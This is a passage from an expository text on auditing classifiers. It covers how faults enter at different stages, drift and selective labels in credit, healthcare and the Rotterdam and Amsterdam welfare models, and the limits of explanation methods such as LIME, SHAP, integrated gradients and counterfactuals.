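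The documentation also has to exist. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that nobody could trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the city checked its variables for discrimination but needed to record those checks better. Rules about documentation do not guarantee that it exists. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025), an audit summary, reports that staff do not always follow the rules for algorithms, so it is not always clear whether they have done enough to reduce the risks. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported in December that the national benefits agency was still using an algorithm that it had not entered in the public register. The agency uses it to find parents who may need help to avoid large repayments, and those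 parents cannot check how it works.

Even faults that people have located can be hard to remove. Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times and still could not eliminate the bias. Given entanglement, we would expect this if the bias came partly from how the city had selected its cases, because each new version would learn the same patterns through the remaining variables.

According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city eventually planned to train a new model only on people it had selected at random, so that any bias in its earlier methods would not carry over. This would have dealt with any bias from the tips and themed checks, but not necessarily with the shortage of young people, since a random sample of 1,000 recipients would include only about 69 under 27. The city then cancelled the new model too, according to a news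 report quoted in Gemeente Rotterdam council papers, so the plan was never tested in use.

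## Why is it hard to tell when an error entered?

Rotterdam introduced faults at different times. The city chose whom to investigate before it trained the model, and it neglected its bias script afterwards. Faults in ordinary software are often easy to date because programmers keep a record of when each line changed. A fault in a classifier can enter at any of at least seven stages, and at several of those stages it leaves no trace in the code.

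| Stage | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Recording | A software update changes a scanner's measurements |
| Labelling | Clerks record some repaid loans as defaults |
| Sampling | The training data include only customers the bank accepted |
| Training | Badly chosen starting weights leave a network with a poor rule |
| Threshold setting | A cut-off chosen on unusual data flags too many people |
| Deployment | The customers change but the rule does not |
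| Retraining | The model's own decisions distort the new training data |

Faults at different stages can produce the same errors. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, works out what happens when a small proportion δ of each class has the wrong label. If a customer's true probability of default is p, the labels suggest

p* = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p).

If 5% of labels are wrong, a customer with a true probability of 16.7% appears to have a probability of 20%. A bank with a 20% threshold will flag everyone whose true probability is above 16.7%, just as if it had set the threshold too low. At a 50% threshold, the same wrong labels change no decisions, because a true probability of 50% still appears as 50%. The bank could therefore use these labels for years without harm and see the first errors only when it lowers the threshold.

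An analyst can't date a fault from one wrong decision, since even a sound classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 12%. In 100 cases that means two extra errors on average, and chance alone often moves the count by three. The analyst would need about 1,900 cases with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, and by then the fault may be months old.

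Missing records make it harder to find where an error entered. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of shortlisting at Barcelona's public employment agency, where candidates also pass through seven stages. Staff did not record the search words they chose or their reasons for shortlisting someone, and the agency did not record whom the search platform had left out, so nobody can now inspect those steps. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result would have depended on its date.

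### When the cases change

A classifier can work well at first and later make errors even though no one has changed it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training cases and later ones. In covariate drift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, as when more students apply for credit cards. In concept drift, the probability of each class for a given description, P(Y | X), changes, as when a recession makes default more likely at every balance. In label shift, the overall share of each class, P(Y), changes.

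Hand tracked a classifier's performance on 92,258 personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. Performance declined although the classifier's weights stayed the same, so Hand attributes the decline to changes in the customers. Hand also compared a decision tree with a linear model. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer.

That was also about when the bank could first have used either model. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank had to wait two years after accepting the 5,000th customer to know how all the first 5,000 had turned out. Defaults can come to light early, but a good customer is confirmed only at the end of the loan, so a bank that didn't wait would train on too many defaulters.

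Recent hospital studies have found similar declines. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within a day. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient who will need intensive care above one who won't, was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which is 1 when the scores are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months, although calibration had already worsened.

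The declines in calibration were more strongly associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. A new way of filling in forms could therefore do more damage than a new mix of patients, though Kopanitsa's study can show only an association. The recording equipment also matters. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which includes interviews about similar problems, lists a change of laboratory hardware among the possible causes. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that only some breast cancer models still performed well with new ultrasound software.

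Whether a model has become worse can depend on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 to the following six years. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need grew from 0.04 to 7.42.

Some models last much longer. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a mortality model trained on Hong Kong admissions from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on the 2017 admissions. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and ranking also held up in the simulation where the bed predictions failed.

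### Labels that arrive late or never

Nobody can count a classifier's errors until the labels arrive. In the computer experiment in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's flags that were right fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor gave a reliable warning. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began when the labels arrived immediately, but it never went off when they took a month. The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so a month's delay left little time to detect the decline.

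Engineers therefore often watch the features instead, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes changes in features as only weakly related to the actual loss of performance. An influx of students might change the features without harming the credit card rule, while a recession could ruin the rule before any feature changed. Kopanitsa is more hopeful about monitoring missing and late inputs, which changed before or at the same time as calibration in the four hospital systems.

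Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* notes that a detector that counts errors cannot always distinguish corrupted data from a real change in the world. The model needs retraining if the world has changed, but retraining on corrupted data would build the corruption into the new model, so in that case going back to an earlier version may be better.

Some labels never become available. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether those it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default. The default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 24%, if all of them would have. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

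In a bail example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a judge detains a defendant, and nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime or missed the trial if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces it to evaluating a new system with data from the decisions of the system it would replace.

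Statisticians can make up for unobserved outcomes with assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, the outcome is unrelated to whether anyone observed it, and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. The first assumption fails if a judge reacts to something in the courtroom that predicts the outcome but is not in the file. The paper can then narrow some quantities to a range, but not a single number.

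### Decisions that become training data

When designers retrain a classifier, its earlier decisions may have shaped the new data. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day they patrol the neighbourhood with more recorded crimes and find one more crime there. After 100 days the records show 111 crimes in the first neighbourhood and still 10 in the second. Every entry is true, but a model trained on these records would rate the first neighbourhood as far more dangerous.

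Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that this kind of loop arises in a mathematical model of police deployment. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the system's inputs can prevent the loop, without access to the system's internal workings.

Decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system that starts without bias. Each positive decision makes a positive outcome 20% more likely, and each negative decision makes one 20% less likely. After about 10,000 steps, retraining on these outcomes has pushed the average errors for two groups to about 0.2 in opposite directions. The bias did not enter at any one point, because each retraining fitted the outcomes correctly and changed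 the model only a little.

### What happened during training?

Training is a long series of steps, and Stein and Raidl give three reasons why neural network training is hard to understand. The first is the starting weights. Designers draw these at random from a chosen distribution, and changing one setting of that distribution can determine whether training succeeds. For one type of unit, the choice changed the test error by up to 12%.

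The second reason is feedback between the weights. Each step changes a weight according to

new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss for that weight),

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The slope depends on all the other weights too. Take a tiny network whose score is u × v, where the right score is 1, the loss is (1 − uv)² and ε is 0.1. If training starts at u = 2 and v = 0, the first step leaves u alone and raises v to 0.4. The second step raises u to 2.016, but only because v is no longer 0. If training starts at u = 0 and v = 2 instead, the two weights swap roles. With a million weights, a change at one step can reflect changes to thousands of others at earlier steps.

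The third reason is that networks are sensitive to their training data and its order. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, an invisibly small change to a single training image altered a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. In another, the accuracy of a network trained to distinguish triangles, ellipses and rectangles depended on how long it trained on simple shapes before more varied ones.

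Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how such systems learn. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that designers often cannot predict the effect of a choice before they train. Designers can still find the effect afterward by saving the weights at every step and repeating a run with one thing changed, although such tests are expensive and rounding in the hardware can make exact repeats difficult. The experiment with the altered image is a comparison of this kind, and it identifies a cause.

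The difficulty also varies between types of model. Burrell's linear spam filter did not depend on its starting weights, so not every model that learns from data is sensitive to them. A process that is unmanageable in detail may also be simple at a larger scale. Stein and Raidl give the example of predators and prey, whose total numbers follow known equations although nobody can write a useful formula for each animal. They suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of training, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that reducing opacity in networks might be "a pipe dream". It may well be impossible to trace every weight step by step, but designers can still test whether a particular choice caused a particular error.

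### The same model at two base rates

Some errors appear even though the model hasn't changed and is easy to understand, because the share of true cases, called the base rate, differs between training and use. Suppose a model catches 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 people are true cases, it flags 350 people correctly and 150 wrongly, so 30% of its flags are wrong. If only 100 are true cases, it flags 70 correctly and 270 wrongly, so about 79% of its flags are wrong.

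| | Half of cases are true | 7% of cases are true |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 70 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Other cases flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 15% |

The model treats each kind of case exactly as it did before. But true cases are now rare, as defaulters were in the credit card data, so most of its flags are wrong.

The meaning of a score changes in the same way. Suppose a model's scores are accurate probabilities when half the cases are true, and then the base rate falls to 7% while everything else stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each case are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A score of 0.56 now means a probability of about 9%. To flag only cases with a probability of at least 56%, the threshold would have to rise from 0.56 to about 0.94.

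### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a classifier with a threshold of 0.56, to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more problems among those it did investigate, and avoid the bias of earlier systems. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing the model in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

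The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender or nationality, and the city removed age after an advisory council of residents objected. The model was also a type designed to be readable. Lighthouse Reports obtained its code and documentation, and the city ran the journalists' tests on the confidential data and gave them the totals.

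The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

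To correct the nationality bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the label, which the model would otherwise have learned through its 15 features. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

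The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the city's own pages date it from April. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed.

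In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, though the city's own analysis had found their decisions biased.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and reduced wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process and left no basis for comparison. Lighthouse Reports had the counts of right and wrong decisions, which makes its less favourable account harder to dismiss.

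### Was the first model biased?

As with COMPAS, whether the first model contained an error at all depends on the measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
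| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

The measures conflict because the groups had different base rates. Working back from the table, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data had the label "investigation worthy". In any group,

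share flagged × false discovery rate = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

because both sides equal the share of the group that the model wrongly flags. If two groups have different base rates, the other three quantities can't all be the same in both, unless the model makes no wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias by one measure will always increase it by another. The equation does not imply this, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

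The trade-off occurred in Amsterdam. Reweighting narrowed the gap in the false positive rate but substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Someone who cares about the false positive share would date the fault to the original training and say that reweighting removed it, while someone who cares about the false discovery rate would say that reweighting made it worse.

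The base rates may have differed because non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes on their forms, or because caseworkers judged them more harshly, which would make the labels biased. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that observational data alone cannot distinguish biased labels from real differences. Amsterdam would have needed a separate check, such as having several caseworkers judge the same applications without seeing the applicant's nationality.

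### What the auditors could and couldn't attribute

Lighthouse Reports could explain part of the pilot's failure. Wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, which suggests that the threshold was too low. We would expect this from a model that was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating and then used on applicants in general. Raising the threshold would have been an easy correction, but the model would then have missed more cases.

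The journalists could not explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, though it had seemed to work on the earlier applications. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022. The people who decided which flags were wrong may have applied different standards, and the pilot was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers. Several of these causes could have acted together.

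The gap may also have been due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The actual numbers may have been more or less conclusive, but the example shows how the model could have looked clearly biased while the city's analysis was inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing because the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating.

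The records were also incomplete. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, so nobody can exactly repeat the test that persuaded the city to go ahead with the pilot. The new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they pointed to the same conclusions.

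## What do explanations of single decisions reveal?

Audits like those in Rotterdam and Amsterdam describe how a classifier treats groups. A person flagged by a classifier usually wants an explanation of one decision, and an exact explanation can take hours to compute for a neural network. The most common alternative is a post-hoc explanation. A separate program produces it after the classifier is trained, either by running the classifier on altered cases or by measuring how sensitive its score is to small changes in the case.

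### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. Like a global surrogate, it imitates the classifier with a simpler model, but only near one case. To explain why a classifier called an email spam, the program makes thousands of copies of the email with different words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's score from the words that are left. Copies that keep more of the original email count for more. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

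Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z stands for each copy in turn, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, and π(z) is its weight. The user also limits how many words g may contain, so that the result is short enough to read.

For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, which limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch makes a photograph sepia, so a list of patches can't show the reason for the label. The weighted sum may also fit badly if the classifier's score is strongly nonlinear close to the case, though LIME can measure and report the misfit.

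### Shapley values: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and SHAP divides the difference between the case's score and a baseline, usually the classifier's average score. Imagine learning the case's feature values one at a time and noting how much each one moves the expected score. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order:

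φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, S stands for each set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the values of the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of adding up feature effects has three properties: the effects sum to the case's score, missing features get no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With 315 features, as in Rotterdam's model, each feature's credit is an average over 2^314 sets of the other features, so a program that must work for any classifier can only estimate it from a sample.

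For a linear model with unrelated features, the formula reduces to each feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the bank's customers owe $800 on average and 30% of them are students. The flagged student, who owes $2,100, then gets +7.46 for balance and −0.45 for student status. Together these raise the sum z from −6.35, the value for an average customer, to 0.66.

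The three properties leave open how to calculate the expected score when some features are unknown. Suppose a filter uses only the word "Hong", and every email contains both "Hong" and "Kong" or neither. If the program fills in unknown words based on the known ones, learning about "Kong" first also reveals "Hong", so each word gets half the credit even though the filter never uses "Kong". If the program fills in unknown words independently, "Hong" gets all the credit, but the program has to score emails that contain only one of the words, and the data has no such emails. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the known features to fill in the unknown ones, but their approximations often assume that features are independent. An auditor looking for proxies could therefore reach a different conclusion from each version.

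### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient lists how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes slightly from its current value. In a linear model, these rates are the weights. For a photograph, a saliency map shows the rates as an image, highlighting the pixels where a slight change would affect the score most.

Gradients can miss a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

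Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case b to the actual case x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average gradient for feature i between b and x).

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The values always add up to the difference between the two scores. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for photographs. The formula then gives no credit to a pixel that is black in the photograph, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

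### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest possible, the "minimum change" defined earlier, but most programs search for a small change without proving that it is the smallest.

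A counterfactual explanation describes the classifier, not the world. If a bank's model favoured Capricorns, "you would have received the loan if you were a Capricorn" would be true even if star signs had no bearing on whether people repay their debts.

A decision can also have many counterfactuals. Undoing any one of the four steps that raised the Rotterdam woman's rank might have changed the decision. She can't undo having children, but she might be able to resolve her trouble with bills. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering what they can change. The smallest change that alters a photograph's classification is often useless as an explanation, because it produces an adversarial example that looks the same as the original.

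### One case, different explanations

A small example shows how these methods differ. Suppose a bank flags customers based on two features, a late payment (A) and a high balance (B). It flags a customer who has both, and the baseline is a customer with neither. We can compare two possible rules, "flag if A and B" and "flag if A or B".

Under the rule "A and B", the first feature added has no effect and the second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Under "A or B", the first feature raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 1/2. But removing A would clear the customer only under "A and B", so the customer can't tell from the Shapley values whether paying on time would have been enough.

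The table adds the other methods. Gradients need a formula that also works between 0 and 1, so the table uses A × B for "and" and A + B − A × B for "or". For LIME, it uses each of the four possible copies once.

| Method | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
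| LIME, weight halved for each deleted feature | 2/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Gradient at the case | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Counterfactual | remove either one | remove both |

LIME distinguishes the rules only if it gives more weight to close copies, and the user chooses how much more. The gradient also distinguishes them, but its zeros for "A or B" suggest that neither feature matters, even though the customer is on the list only because of them. Only the counterfactual directly gives the customer something to do.

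### Does the explanation depend on the classifier?

An explanation should change if the classifier changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, which destroys what the network has learned. They compared the saliency maps before and after for a large network trained on ImageNet photographs and for smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

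Two methods failed the test because they produced nearly the same map whether the network's weights were trained or random. One was guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network's ReLUs. The other combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from the last convolutional layer. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM alone passed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original map. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which reproduces some of the input image in the map. An analyst judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

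In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

Later work qualifies these failures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes depends on the task. It combined several objects in each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed in this setting, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every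 tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, though the result depended on how the weights were randomised.

A method can pass this test without explaining anything. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same decision, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant that the explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. For example, a bankruptcy might count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and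 against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on eight models and four datasets. Their measures included feature agreement, which is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists.

For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of explanation methods. Agreement was generally higher for a network trained on seven features of COMPAS defendants, but two lists of five features drawn at random from seven would share about 71% of their entries on average. Even on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

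The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches of a photograph had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings of single pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the table above, the gradient and the Shapley values differ because they measure different things, and each is correct by its own definition. But people rarely choose between methods on that basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

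*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree more. This could usefully simplify the classifier's behaviour near each case. But agreement alone is not evidence that the explanations are useful. In the table, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly, yet neither distinguishes the two rules.

### What attributions can't establish

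*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the and/or problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, whenever the classifier adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get if it were the only one.

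For example, suppose two banks score customers by balance alone. Both have an average score of 0.4 and give a customer who owes $1,500 a score of 0.6. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 0.2 at both banks. But around $1,500, the score might rise with balance at one bank and fall at the other, so the customer can't tell from the attribution whether paying off some debt would help.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of changes we want to know about. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and follow flat pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as "rising" and "falling". Then

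specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour correctly for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1/2 for both, so no use of the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five tables and three image collections). For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the score, and if the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables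 but not on images.

The theorem matters because people read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a drug's estimated benefit. But a rule can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the estimate. For linear models, all these methods recover the effect of a change exactly, which suggests that the problem comes partly from the classifier's complexity.

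### When does an explanation add information?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make that suggestion precise. They start with all the classifiers that might be in use, such as all decision trees, keep those that give the known score for the case, and then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of scores on other cases. If it doesn't, any firm conclusion about other cases must rest on something other than the explanation.

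For tables of data, common explanations are provably uninformative when the classifier could be arbitrarily complex. The proof for gradients starts with any smooth function and any finite list of other cases. We can bend the function in a tiny region around the explained case until it has whatever gradient we like there, without changing its value for any case on the list. The gradient therefore doesn't rule out any values for those cases. SHAP explanations are also uninformative when trees can be of any depth, and collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

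Explanations become informative once we know that the classifier is simple enough. Gradients are informative if they can't change too fast from place to place, and SHAP is informative for a single tree with a known maximum depth. A counterfactual describes a whole region if it is provably the smallest change that alters the class, because everything closer to the case must then have the same class as the case. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs just find some change that works. When the classifier can be arbitrarily complex, such a change guarantees nothing about any other case.

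These results can make explanations look better or worse than they are. Every real tree has some maximum depth, so a SHAP explanation of it is informative in principle. But the proof for a tree of depth K uses more than 2^K cases, which is about 500 for a depth of 9 and over a billion for a depth of 30, so the information might be too slight to use. "Uninformative", in turn, means only that no conclusion about other cases is certain. A doctor or an engineer may still find a hint useful if it is often right. Günther and colleagues accept such explanations for exploring data and debugging, and object to them mainly where people expect reliable answers, as in court.

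### Do explanations help people find faults?

Some explanations have directly revealed a fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of its test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned the format of the messages, and its accuracy on websites about the two subjects was only 57.3%.

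Online workers with no training in machine learning then saw explanations from this classifier and from one trained on cleaned-up data. The second classifier was less accurate on the test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Most workers picked the one that did better on the websites, although the other had the higher test score. In a further experiment, workers marked words that the classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

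In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group that saw the predictions twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

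Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that several atoms got identical values despite having different neighbours. This led them to an unintentional flaw in the network's design, which failed to combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

In all these examples, someone could see from the highlighted features that something was wrong, but many of the faults described earlier would not show up this way. For the American health model, a list of the features that raised a patient's score would have correctly explained the predicted cost, but would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict. In Rotterdam, an attribution might have assigned a large share of the score to the unexplained language code "0" without showing what the code meant.

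Results with non-experts are modest. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. The type of explanation had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.008), and people who saw the paper's own method judged more accurately than those who saw the alternative. But the effect accounted for only about 7% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Accuracy here also includes accepting correct predictions, so it doesn't show how many more errors people caught.

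Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others, who found that even data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

### Better baselines and narrower questions

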